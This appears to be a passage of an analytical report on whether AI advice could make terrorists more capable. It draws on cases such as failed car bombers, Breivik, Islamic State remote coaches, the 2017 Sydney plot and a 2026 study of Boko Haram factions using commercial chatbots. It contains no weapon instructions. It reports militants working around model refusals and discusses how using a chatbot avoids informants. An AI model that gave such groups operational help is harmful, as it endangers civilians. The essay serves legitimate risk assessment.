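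For many lone attackers, access to a manufactured weapon takes the place of skill. The engineers who designed a rifle or a truck have already done the difficult work for whoever obtains one, whereas someone making a bomb at home has no such help.

### Educated and trained bombers who failed

In June 2007, Bilal Abdulla, a hospital doctor, and Kafeel Ahmed, an engineer studying for a doctorate, left two car bombs in central London. They tried to detonate both, but neither exploded. The next day they drove a jeep into the terminal at Glasgow Airport. Ahmed died of his injuries, and nobody else was killed.

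In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney described terrorism as a craft and argued that well-educated people are not necessarily good at it. He wrote that the doctors in the 2007 case lacked the bomb-making skills of the "petty criminals" who had attacked London's transport network two years earlier.

The contrast between doctors and criminals is overdrawn. Ahmed was not a medical doctor, and Mohammad Sidique Khan, who led the 2005 bombers, had a degree and worked in a primary school. A more relevant difference is that Khan and one of the others had travelled to Pakistan, where they probably trained with al-Qaeda. This fits Kenney's general argument better. In five months of fieldwork on Islamist militancy in Britain and Spain, he found that militants got technical knowledge from manuals, while those who went to training camps also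 learned from experienced practitioners. A medical or engineering degree does not provide that kind of practice or teaching.

Faisal Shahzad's car bomb failed even though he was well educated and had been trained in explosives. Shahzad, an American citizen born in Pakistan, held a master's degree in business and had worked as a financial analyst. He spent several weeks with the Pakistani Taliban, who gave him money and about five days of explosives training. On 1 May 2010 he left the bomb in Times Square in New York, tried to set it off and walked away. Street vendors noticed smoke and alerted the police, but the bomb had already failed. Police arrested him two days later on an aircraft about to leave for Dubai.

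Shahzad clearly intended to attack, he had money and materials, and nobody stopped him in time. His case shows how little "trained" can mean. Five days with an instructor may teach someone to follow a procedure under supervision, but not necessarily to repeat it alone months later with different materials. Databases that record only whether a plotter had training put Shahzad in the same category as someone who spent years in a war zone, which may be one reason Jensen and colleagues found no clear effect of training.

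Lack of skill may not fully explain these failures. Bombers who fear that a purchase will attract attention may settle for what they can buy quietly, as Aum did when it avoided scientific suppliers. Their problem is then partly access, though a more skilled person might have managed with the same materials or recognised that they were inadequate.

### Anders Breivik

The strongest counterexample is Anders Breivik, who had neither a teacher nor a relevant education. On 22 July 2011, acting alone, he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo's government quarter and 69 in an attack on a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. Kenney had argued a year earlier that the internet was a poor way to learn practical skills, but Breivik apparently managed with little else.

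He had an unusual amount of time. He moved in with his mother in 2006, which kept his living costs low, and paid for his preparations with credit cards and savings from an earlier business. In the spring of 2011 he rented a farm, where he lived mostly alone, with no job and few visitors, and worked on the attack for nearly three months. His diary describes setbacks and periods of low morale, but he carried on.

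Breivik claimed to have prepared for nine years. Much of what is known about his preparation comes from his own writings and testimony, and he had reason to exaggerate his patience because he wanted to be seen as a disciplined soldier. But no one disputes that he rented a farm and went months without work.

At his trial in 2012, Anders Breivik said he had first planned several bombs but settled for one because the work was much harder than he had expected. If that is true, a lack of competence limited even the most successful lone bomber in recent European history. It reduced the scale of the bombing but did not prevent it, and he killed most of his victims with guns he had bought legally.

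Breivik's competence also explains only part of the death toll. Norway's official commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already approved, and that police could realistically have reached Utøya sooner. With better methods, the security service might have learned about Breivik beforehand, though the commission did not conclude that it should have been able to stop him.

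Breivik's case suggests that a lone attacker can acquire practical skill without a teacher, by making mistakes, noticing them and trying again, if he has privacy, money and months to spare. Most plotters lack at least one of these. Good advice could reduce mistakes and shorten preparation, which would bring the task within reach of less patient people and give the authorities less time to notice. But advice can't provide a secluded place to work, and a single success doesn't show how many other people tried something similar and gave up.

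### How lone attackers prepare

Research on larger numbers of lone attackers suggests that Breivik's discipline was unusual. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no uniform profile. Many, but not all, were socially isolated. Other people generally knew about their extremist beliefs and sometimes knew that they intended to act violently. The paper also reports that they regularly did things an observer could have detected, often in connection with a wider movement.

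Such openness is risky for anyone whose plan takes months, because a friend who hears about it early has many more chances to become worried and report it. When the attack is planned for the next day, there is almost no time for a report to reach the police. Keeping quiet is part of competence in the broad sense used here, but many lone actors probably talk because they want recognition or company, and instruction would not change that.

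*The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 people from the general population. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, a diagnosed mental disorder and low self-control. They were also more likely to be unemployed or to have served in the armed forces, and less likely to have been to university. Gambetta and Hertog, by contrast, found that members of Islamist groups were often highly educated.

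Several of these traits seem badly suited to slow technical work. Unemployment gives a person time, but someone with little self-control may not use it to repeat a tedious task until it works. Military experience is more useful with a gun than with most other weapons. However, these are average differences, and the study may exaggerate some of them because it compared what is known about terrorists with what members of the public said about themselves. The averages also matter less because a small minority of patient lone actors, such as Breivik, could account for most of the danger from difficult methods.

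### Mass killing with little skill

Some attackers with a truck or a gun have killed more people than most bombers do. On 14 July 2016, Mohamed Lahouaiej Bouhlel drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. He worked as a delivery driver, so he already had the only technical skill the attack required. A month earlier, Omar Mateen had shot and killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida. He was a security guard who knew how to handle firearms, and he had bought his guns legally shortly before the attack. During the siege at the club, Mateen told police he had explosives, but they found none.

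Both men had some relevant experience, but millions of people can drive a lorry or fire a gun. Like the skilled and well-supplied plotters in the earlier table, such attackers would gain almost nothing from technical advice.

A method that needs little skill does not guarantee a high death toll. Just Security lists nine vehicle attacks on civilians between 2016 and 2018 by people apparently inspired by the Islamic State. Six of them killed fewer than ten people each. In one of those six, at Ohio State University, a campus police officer quickly shot the attacker, who was the only person killed. Some of the attackers also used knives. The driving required about the same skill each time, so most of the variation in deaths must come from the crowd, the vehicle, the response and luck.

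Physical protection can therefore make a large difference. New Orleans had installed steel posts to keep vehicles off Bourbon Street, but they had stopped working reliably and were gone by New Year's Eve, so Jabbar needed no special ability to drive onto the street.

Australia shows how much access to guns can matter. The country tightened its gun laws after a mass shooting in 1996, and jihadists there have often struggled to obtain firearms. Some were detected because they contacted undercover officers while looking for a weapon. Between 2014 and 2024, 11 jihadist attacks in Australia killed a total of seven people. Most were stabbings, and only three involved guns. The alleged Bondi attackers legally owned six firearms and used three of them. The shooting killed more than twice as many people in a few minutes as the 11 earlier attacks combined.

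The difference went beyond access, since the gunmen worked as a pair and the Akrams had allegedly practised with firearms in the countryside. But practising with a gun requires access to one. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) recommended that Australian governments prioritise a nationally consistent firearms agreement and a gun buyback scheme, both meant to limit access.

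Easy methods also require less persistent intent. Just Security notes that Bouhlel's fascination with the Islamic State seems to have been recent, and that he watched its videos in the weeks before the attack. Jabbar reportedly considered harming his family and friends before he chose New Orleans. Someone whose aims change that quickly may carry out an attack that takes days to prepare, but could easily lose interest in one that takes a year. Breivik had to stay committed through months of lonely and frustrating work, and very few people have intent that strong.

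### Whether better advice would change the choice of weapon

Competence may matter more to lone attackers than these cases suggest. People may choose guns and vehicles because they know they could not build a working bomb. If so, their limited skill affects the outcome before any attack begins, and an AI model that gave them more skill or confidence could move some of them to more destructive methods.

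There is good evidence that attackers who want to use explosives fall back on easier methods when they can't. In 2014 the Islamic State's spokesman urged followers who could not get a bomb or a bullet to kill with whatever they had. The cell behind the Barcelona attacks of August 2017 was planning larger attacks with explosives until an accidental explosion destroyed the house where its members were working. The survivors turned to vehicles and knives, killing 16 people. The London plotters of 2007 drove into Glasgow Airport after their car bombs failed, and the Columbine attackers entered the school after their bombs failed. Better advice might have kept these attackers to their original plans.

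Whether that would have led to more deaths depends on how much better the advice was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers can choose between a shooting and a bombing and already have access to what either requires.

| Method | Undetected | Competence | Deaths per completed attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8 | 432 |
| Bombing, without AI help | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 60 |
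| Bombing, with AI help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 | 180 |

Bombers are more likely to be detected because they have more to buy and need more time. In this example, AI help triples their competence, but anyone it persuades to switch from a gun to a bomb is still likely to kill fewer people. Bombings would match shootings only if competence rose to 0.72. If a completed bombing killed 60 people on average instead of 20, a competence of 0.24 would be enough, and with the same AI help, switching to a bomb would kill more people on average than staying with a gun. The objection is therefore strongest for the most destructive weapons, where even an attack with a poor chance of success can have a higher expected death toll than a smaller, more reliable one.

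If AI help raised attackers' confidence more than their competence, some would fail or get caught. Others might lose some time and then fall back on a gun or a vehicle, as the Glasgow attackers did within a day.

The calculation assumes that the attacker must choose one method, but the attackers at Columbine, New Orleans and Bondi had an easy way to kill and tried to add a difficult one. A working bomb could therefore have caused deaths beyond those from the gun or the truck. Among lone attackers and pairs, technical help could make the most difference to these people, because they already had the will and a way of reaching a crowd. The Columbine attackers, at least, also had every material they needed for their main plan. Building the bombs would still risk discovery before they could use either weapon.

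Where guns are easy to get, a person who wants to kill many strangers has less reason to attempt a bomb. In Britain or Australia, where gun laws are strict, the same person may have to choose between a knife, a vehicle and a bomb, so the ability to make a bomb could matter more. Strict gun laws still save lives, since most people who cannot get a gun do not manage to build a bomb instead. But these laws make it more important that AI models do not help with alternatives to guns.

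## The Islamic State's remote coaches, 2014 to 2017

A lone attacker who cannot build a bomb might do better with an expert to consult. From 2014 the Islamic State offered its supporters something similar. Members of the group, mostly in Syria, exchanged private messages with sympathisers abroad, sometimes for months, and advised them on whom to attack and how. Researchers call these members virtual planners, virtual entrepreneurs or cybercoaches. They are the nearest historical parallel to an AI adviser, because they gave patient, individual instruction from far away to people who were willing but mostly unskilled.

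### What the coaches supplied

Remote coaching was older than the Islamic State. Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher with al-Qaeda in Yemen, had emailed radicalised Westerners and helped at least one of them with a plot. Encrypted messaging apps made such contact easier and more private. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (Cragin and Weil, 2018) argues that the group turned to coaching as a fallback because Western governments and tighter border security in Turkey had made it harder to send trained fighters home.

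The best-known English-speaking coaches were about a dozen mostly Western members in Raqqa, whom the FBI nicknamed "the Legion". The most prominent was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker.

Much of their help was encouragement. Hussain assured a New Yorker that his friend's planned suicide attack was religiously permissible. Another coach, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, told Emanuel Lutchman of Rochester, New York, that he had to prove himself with an attack at home before he could join the group in Libya. Coaches also chose targets. Hussain gave an Ohio man, Munir Abdulkader, the name and address of a soldier to kill, then suggested attacking a police station too. Some coaches provided money or contacts. Al-Sudani arranged for $700 to reach Mohamed Jalloh, a former national guardsman in Virginia, and introduced him to a possible accomplice.

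Technical instruction played a small part in the American plots, most of which involved guns or knives. Michael Steinbach, a senior FBI official, said that the coaches often motivated people, showed them a menu of targets and left the rest to them. This kind of help mainly strengthens intent. An adviser has little to teach someone who plans a stabbing, so the overall record of coaching is a poor measure of how much expert advice can improve competence. The few plots that involved bombs or poisons are better evidence.

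### How many plots had a coach

Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, who study extremism at George Washington University, counted 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. Coaches had been in touch with the plotters in at least eight of them, or 21%. Jalil Aziz, the suspect in one of the eight, had mainly helped others who wanted to travel to Syria.

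Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, also counted 38 plots, by coincidence, in Europe between January 2014 and October 2016. They found online instruction in 19, or half, which may be too high. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, went through their case descriptions and found about 13 (34%) that mentioned online instruction or contact, several of them only as a possibility. The European plots all had some link to the Islamic State, which may be a narrower category than the American one, so the half found in Europe is not quite comparable to the fifth found in the United States.

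In *Operation Silves*, Zammit (2020) counted up to 24 jihadist plots in Australia between September 2014 and April 2020, five of which involved a coach.

Cragin and Weil found that coached attacks in Europe and the United States were less successful than those by returning foreign fighters, which is unsurprising because experience seems to help. Zammit reports that the same research also found coached plots less likely to kill anyone than plots by people who started on their own. This is harder to explain, since advice should not make attackers worse.

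One explanation is that contact with a coach helped the police. In a hypothetical example, plotters each have a 10% chance of executing an attack competently and a 60% chance of going undetected, so 6% succeed. A coach raises their chance of competent execution to 30%, but the messages and the coach's other contacts reduce their chance of going undetected to 15%, so only 4.5% succeed. A low success rate is therefore compatible with useful advice.

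Coached and solitary plotters may also have differed to begin with, since someone who looks for a coach may be less able to act alone. A coach may push for a more ambitious attack than the recruit would have chosen. Records could distort the comparison too, because a coached plotter who gives up leaves messages behind, while a solitary one may leave nothing.

### Whether coaching changed the threat

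Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens called coaching a game changer because a coach needs few resources, can build a trusting relationship with a recruit without meeting him, and lets the group claim attacks it could not have organised itself. War on the Rocks went further, arguing that the method had "revolutionized" how jihadists organised attacks abroad. Nesser and colleagues agreed that more terrorists were receiving instruction online, but thought the Islamic State's campaign in Europe was less new than most people assumed.

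Mueller replied that the coaches had achieved very little. They could not control their recruits or judge their competence from a distance, and many recruits were hopeless. Lutchman was mentally ill and had no money, and all three of his supposed accomplices were working for the FBI, which paid the $40 for his machete and other supplies. Abdulkader had apparently never handled a gun before he visited a shooting range to prepare. Hussain seems not to have considered that the third person in their plot might be an informant.

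Informants or undercover agents got into five of the seven American plots Mueller examined. In Jalloh's case, the accomplice his coach recommended was an FBI informant. Recruits and coaches usually had to find each other on open social media, where the FBI was also looking, before they could move to private messages.

Only attackers died in the seven plots. In the most serious one, two men with rifles attacked an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. One of them had exchanged 109 encrypted messages that day with someone overseas, reportedly Hussain. Police killed both men before they could enter the building, and the only other casualty was a security officer, who was wounded.

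Mueller's American cases include every plot on the other side's list except Aziz's, so they are not a selective sample. His foreign examples are more open to question, because several come from a newspaper investigation that describes many bungled plots, including one in India where two pistols arranged by the coaches were unusable. He discusses the fatal attacks in Europe, but accepts a substantial role for coaching only in the murder of a priest in Normandy. He leaves out Southeast Asia, which Cragin and Weil saw as a possible warning of what was to come.

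The table lists the main fatal attacks that someone has linked to a coach.

| Attack | Killed | Weapon | Link to a coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris area, January 2015 (Amedy Coulibaly) | 5 | Guns | Guidance by email |
| Jakarta, January 2016 | 4 | Mainly guns | Coached |
| Police officer's home near Paris, June 2016 | 2 | Knife | Suspected |
| Church in Normandy, July 2016 | 1 | Knife | Coached |
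| Christmas market in Berlin, December 2016 | 11 at the market | Truck | Suspected |

These attacks killed at least 23 people, so coaching was deadlier than Mueller's examples suggest. Ten of them died in the three attacks that Zammit treats as guided by a coach. Coaches may have played a larger role than this, because investigators often cannot read encrypted messages, and Mueller tends to treat a lack of published evidence as a sign that there was no coaching. Their role could also have been smaller, since the Islamic State tended to claim attacks it had little to do with.

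However, none of the five attacks required much technical skill, and Coulibaly was not a beginner. He had belonged to a French jihadist network that dated back to 2003. If coaches made a difference in these cases, it was probably by persuading someone to attack, choosing the target or setting the date. The European deaths therefore weaken Mueller's claim that coaching hardly mattered, but not his claim that it failed to make incapable people capable.

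The Islamic State's trained teams did much better with difficult weapons than the attackers it coached remotely. Most of the people jihadists killed in Europe between 2014 and 2016 died in three attacks. Cells the group had trained and sent carried out two of them, in Paris and Brussels, and no evidence of a coach has emerged in the third, the truck attack in Nice. Hegghammer (2016) notes in *The Future of Jihadism in Europe* that all nine Paris attackers had functioning suicide vests and that they struck three places almost simultaneously. One coached bomber, by contrast, killed only himself when his device exploded too early. Training was not the teams' only advantage, since the group also gave them money, equipment and colleagues.

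Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens have better evidence for their claim about the number of attempts. The French coach Rachid Kassim was thought to be behind more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016, and investigators also linked him to the Normandy murder. Using little more than a phone, one man could start many plots, and a few could succeed even if most recruits were incompetent.

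### When the coach had something difficult to teach

Coached plots with homemade weapons had mixed results. In May 2015 a Melbourne teenager built pipe bombs under Hussain's instructions, so coaching could take at least one beginner as far as making a weapon, though this does not show that the bombs would have worked. The Indian group could not make explosives despite about 17 months of coaching, materials that its coach had secretly arranged, an instructional video and someone to consult. Police were listening to the group's calls but had not yet stepped in, so this failure meets the test for a competence limit. The Cologne ricin suspect allegedly received online advice from a man with suspected links to the Islamic State, but the suspect's arrest left the value of that advice untested.

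The most revealing case is the Sydney plot of 2017, which Zammit reconstructed from court records. Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, Lebanese-born brothers who had worked in manual trades, supported the Islamic State. A third brother, Tarek, was fighting for it in Syria and put them in touch with a man the courts called "the Controller". Danish journalists identified him as Basil Hassan, an engineering graduate from Denmark. Hassan is believed to be dead, and no court has tested the allegation against him.

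Recruiting through a family solved several of the problems Mueller had described. The security services were not watching Tarek's brothers closely, he knew they were sincere, and nobody had to advertise for an accomplice on social media. The brothers told no one about the plot, and it went undetected for six months.

The group also posted them a nearly finished bomb from Turkey, which arrived in April 2017. This solved most of the access problem, and they needed much less skill than they would have to make a bomb themselves. Khaled completed it under close supervision, sending photographs of his progress and receiving feedback. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that nobody was known to have sent bomb components and instructions to a Western country in this way before.

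On 15 July 2017 the brothers took the bomb to Sydney airport. They meant to destroy an Etihad flight carrying 400 passengers by hiding the bomb in the luggage of a fourth brother, Amer, who knew nothing about it. An airline worker objected to the amount of Amer's hand luggage. Khaled feared the attention would lead someone to the bomb, so he took it out of the bag and let Amer fly without it.

The judge attributed Khaled's decision to self-preservation, so his fear of detection ended the attempt and his intent proved weaker than the coach had assumed. Khaled then lied to Hassan, claiming that Amer had returned the bag on his own initiative. The bomb had not malfunctioned, and the police learned of the plot only 11 days after the attempt. Even if Khaled had gone ahead, airport security would probably have stopped the bomb. Police later tested a replica at several airports, and the screening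 systems detected it every time.

The brothers' two other plans required them to make the weapon themselves. Khaled received a video on producing explosives, tried to follow it and decided it was too difficult and dangerous. They also tried to make a poison gas. On 29 July Khaled sent Hassan pictures of his work and said he was unsure whether he had done it correctly. According to the forensic evidence, he had not. Police arrested both brothers about an hour after he sent the pictures, three days after a foreign intelligence service, reportedly Israel's, had warned Australia. Khaled was sentenced to 40 years and Mahmoud to 36.

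The same men with the same coach therefore assembled a functioning bomb when they received most of it ready-made, but did not produce a weapon when they had only instructions and raw materials. Few other cases separate the effect of advice from that of supplies so clearly. The case is still limited evidence, because police arrested the brothers when they had barely begun on the gas, and with more time the brothers might have corrected their mistakes.

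The Lowy Institute thought the parcel method was unlikely to work again because it had depended on surprise. A coach in Syria tried something similar in 2018, sending two hidden bombs to a supposed sympathiser in Lebanon who was actually an intelligence agent.

### How far a chatbot resembles a coach

Lawfare reports that the number of coached plots fell drastically after 2016, as air strikes and other operations killed important planners and the Islamic State lost most of its territory. Remote coaching survived, especially in the group's Afghan branch, but the early coaches had been few and hard to replace. Four of the most influential died in 2015 and 2016, and a fifth was arrested.

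An AI model does not have this weakness. It can answer any number of people at any hour, however many questions they ask, and it cannot be killed in an air strike. It can also draw on more knowledge than most of the coaches had. Hussain's background was in hacking, and some of the advice he and others gave was little more than telling people to stab someone. Hassan, unusually, had technical training, and the plot he supervised went further than most.

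The larger advantage of a chatbot over a remote coach may be that the attacker need not trust a stranger. The American recruits had to reveal themselves to find a coach, which often exposed them to the FBI as well. Even a genuine member of the group could be a danger to a recruit. AVERT's *Which Australian terrorist plots have been directly connected to Islamic State* describes two men in Sydney who planned a bombing and stabbings in early 2015 with an overseas contact named Rahman. Rahman was apparently trying to leave the Islamic State and was passing on details of the plot, which eventually reached the security services. Someone who consults only a chatbot avoids these particular risks.

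An attacker who turns to an AI model instead of a human coach runs a different risk, because the company that provides the model may examine the conversation and report him. The Islamic State's coaches had no wish to inform on their recruits, and the apps they used kept messages from the police. Reporting protects people only if companies notice a dangerous conversation and act in time. It offers no protection when someone runs an openly released model on his own computer.

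A chatbot that taught plotters no better than a human coach could still be more dangerous if using it didn't make them easier to detect. In the earlier invented example, the coached plotters had a 0.3 chance of competent execution and a 0.15 chance of going undetected, so 4.5% of them succeeded. If a chatbot gave them the same skill but left their chance of going undetected at 0.4, 12% would succeed, twice as many as without any help.

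A chatbot cannot post a parcel from Turkey, send $700 or introduce an accomplice, and this lack of material support favours the defenders. In Sydney the parcel probably contributed more than the instruction, so a model that provided only advice would have left the Khayats with the two plans on which they were making little progress. This limit matters less when an attacker can buy everything he needs locally and lacks only the knowledge to use it.

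Coaches also offered recruits more than technical help. Recruits admired men like Hussain because these men lived in the self-declared caliphate and could speak for it. Some people who wanted to go to Syria attacked at home instead. By one count, would-be travellers in Europe started 25 plots between January 2014 and June 2019, of which eight became attacks that killed seven people in total. A commercial chatbot cannot offer recruits a cause to join or promise them a welcome afterwards. It may strengthen someone's resolve by agreeing with him, but it lacks the authority of a movement he already believes in. If the coaches did most of their damage by influencing recruits' intent, an adviser that added only competence would lack much of their effect.

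Being unable to vet recruits matters less for a chatbot than it did for the coaches. A coach who spent time on someone like Lutchman had less time for more capable recruits and risked exposing his other contacts. A chatbot has neither problem when an incompetent person asks it for help. Most incompetent people would still fail, but a capable person would not have to wait for a coach to notice him.

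A remote coach and a chatbot both depend on what the attacker tells them, and neither can make him honest or brave. Khaled was too ashamed or afraid to tell Hassan why the bomb had missed the flight. Better instruction also would not have removed the airport screening or the foreign intelligence service that uncovered the plot.

On this record, the main advantages of a chatbot over a human coach are that it is always available and that an attacker can approach it without meeting an informant. Those advantages could outweigh the loss of the coach for someone who already has the will and can get the materials, but not for someone who needs money, a weapon or encouragement. An armed group can also combine the two kinds of help by training its members with AI and still giving them weapons and a reason to fight.

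## Boko Haram's use of AI

Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, already had weapons, fighters and a cause, and appears to have added advice from AI. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. The former members said commanders and specialists routinely consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before the study, researchers had mostly relied on jihadists' online posts to infer how they used AI, which made it look like a propaganda tool.

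The insurgency has two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) belongs to the Islamic State's global network, and the other is usually called JAS. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million. The fighting began in 2009, long before chatbots, so these groups did not need AI to be dangerous.

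### Who spoke to Juelich and what they could know

Juelich has studied Boko Haram for almost a decade and wrote *Turbulence and Stability* (2024), a doctoral thesis on civilians who cooperate with the group. She still needed a lot of time to build enough trust for people to talk, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports. Their accounts matter because ordinary fighters saw little of the AI work.

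Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, but the events they describe are older. The study covers 2023 and 2024, and only one former member could speak about 2025, according to an AFP interview with Juelich in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The models these fighters used were much weaker than today's. AI companies say their safeguards have also improved since then, but the study did not test that claim.

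The testimony about how the factions organized their use of AI deserves more trust than the testimony about whether it made their bombs more powerful. A commander would have seen who came to teach, who was allowed to use the laptops and who paid for the accounts. Members of both factions described similar arrangements, and they are unlikely to have invented the story together because the factions are rivals and had different trainers. A participant would find it much harder to judge AI's effect on a bomb. A bomb-maker who consulted a chatbot for a year also had another year of practice, and may credit the chatbot with what he learned himself.

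People who have left an armed group may also want to make it sound formidable or play down their own part in it. Juelich could not interview fighters who died following bad advice, so the sample may over-represent those for whom the advice worked.

The AI companies' records could settle some of these questions. In their replies to the Washington Examiner, OpenAI and Anthropic described their policies and safeguards but did not confirm or dispute the fighters' accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, gave the accounts some outside support, telling France 24 that the interviews fitted what his own work had begun to uncover.

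### What the fighters used AI for

In the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich described AI as a round-the-clock assistant that Boko Haram consulted before, during and after attacks. Much of the work was mundane, such as logistics and vehicle repair.

Captured weapons are the clearest example. Both factions take much of their equipment from soldiers and military bases, and often did not know how to use or maintain it. They used to ask contacts elsewhere in the jihadist network, then wait for a reply or for an instructor to arrive. Former members said a chatbot could now identify the weapon and help fighters maintain it straight away.

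Commanders also asked AI how to respond to new army measures, coordinate attacks by smaller units and get motorcycles across the trenches dug around military bases. After attacks, they used it to work out what had gone wrong. Bomb-makers consulted it about the design of their devices and said the results were more powerful. ISWAP members made it an important part of their efforts to arm drones.

Some of this did not require AI. One former fighter recalled an assault in which 60 of 200 men died, and credited AI with teaching the group that it sometimes made sense to send far fewer. Losing nearly a third of a force gives a commander good reason to reconsider his tactics, even without AI advice.

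The advice was also sometimes wrong. Members told Juelich that they still had to judge the answers for themselves. They described people dying in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, although Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or people had carried them out badly. The models also refused some requests, which former members described as a manageable obstacle.

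### How the factions organised it

According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, ISWAP members described repeated training sessions by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a workshop where trainers demonstrated chatbots on a large screen. One former commander said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and answered questions online afterwards. JAS said it had also received training through other jihadist contacts.

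Both factions then created specialist units to consult the models, turn the answers into advice for commanders and train others. Most units had five to 20 members, though one former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reports that engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers staffed these units. The units also managed paid subscriptions to several AI services, with help from Islamic State contacts abroad.

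Only commanders of middle rank or higher could use the models. Ordinary fighters had to send their questions up the chain of command and wait for an answer. Juelich explains that the factions rely heavily on coercion and do not trust their foot soldiers, and that they also restrict these fighters' access to phones and the internet.

The remote coaches of 2014 to 2017 advised recruits one at a time. In Nigeria, the Islamic State instead taught an organisation to find answers itself, so the skill no longer depended on a coach in Syria staying alive or on any one member of the group.

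Kempkey and colleagues point out that conflicts spread practical knowledge that AI advice lacks, such as how to use a technology under real conditions and against an enemy who adapts. They cite the growth of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, alongside reports that cartel members had sought drone training in Ukraine. They conclude that what has spread so far is human skill, not knowledge of AI. The trainers Juelich describes complicate this argument because they carried knowledge of AI by the same route, so a group can receive both together.

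### Which obstacle AI eased

Boko Haram had intent, weapons, money, territory and years of combat experience. By the standard of the earlier table, it resembles the skilled, well-supplied plotters much more than the unskilled ones. But even an experienced guerrilla may not know how to maintain an unfamiliar gun. A group that captures a weapon none of its members can operate is an unusually clear example of access without competence.

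The factions had previously got help with that problem from their contacts, so AI mainly let them solve it faster. Delay can still matter in a war, because a weapon that fighters can't use for weeks is no help in the next attack.

ISWAP had the motorcycles and the riders but could not get across the trenches. A former member said that the group got the idea from a film, asked AI how to do it and practised until it worked. The advice and the practice both contributed, but it is unclear from the interviews whether the practice alone would have been enough.

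The study did not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities, and HSToday notes that it does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a passage that comes close to that claim, describing complex operations, such as drone attacks on several sites at once, that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". But the passage is about how several improvements combine, and does not address whether the group could have made the same improvements more slowly in other ways.

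Drones provide the best evidence for a larger effect. Juelich says that ISWAP had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign assistance, but that AI finally gave it the specific answers it needed. Armed drones were new to ISWAP, though not to warfare. If that account is right, AI removed an obstacle that other kinds of help had not. However, people tend to credit the last thing they tried, and the group may have already learned most of what it needed from its earlier experiments and foreign instructors.

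Battlefield results cannot show whether AI made the group stronger either. Samuel (2025), in *Unseen advances, quiet offensives*, reports that ISWAP overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025, soon after the period that most of the interviews cover. The timing fits that explanation, but it fits others equally well. The Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* emphasises espionage, which generally preceded the attacks. Juelich herself warns that too many other factors are involved to attribute a group's growing power to AI.

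Even a modest gain from AI would matter at this scale. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, guesses in the same podcast that AI improves some activities of some groups by 5% or 10%, and perhaps 20%. The institute counted more than 200 ISWAP attacks and at least 500 deaths since the start of the 2025 offensive. As an illustration, if AI had made those attacks 10% deadlier, it would account for about 45 of the 500 deaths, roughly twice as many as died in all the main attacks linked to the Islamic State's remote coaches.

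### What the interviews change for the sceptics

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published two months before the study, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) found little evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability. They accepted that it makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but thought most other threats were hypothetical. They also shared the view, described earlier, that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools.

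The interviews weaken the first part of this argument. Glazzard and colleagues cite an unpublished paper in which Hegghammer suggested that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Former members of both Boko Haram factions described many such needs. Their article also suggests that jihadists may hesitate to rely on algorithms because their movements prize religious authority. That may be true of sermons and propaganda, but the commander quoted in Juelich's title, who said that God had helped the group and so would AI, evidently saw no conflict.

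Evidence was scarce partly because few researchers had looked for it. Glazzard and colleagues mention a review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which considered, in passing, how terrorists might benefit from better access to information. Outside researchers can study propaganda because it is public, but they can find no trace of a bomb-maker's questions to an AI. The lack of evidence in May 2026 was therefore only weak evidence that such use was rare.

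The interviews support their observation about cheap and simple tools. A chatbot subscription is cheap and easy to use, and Boko Haram applied it to guns, motorcycles and bombs it already had. Their scepticism about chemical and biological weapons also still holds, since neither faction has acquired any. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich heard that the leaders had discussed biological ones, but these seemed out of reach. The controversy was over releasing such a weapon rather than acquiring it.

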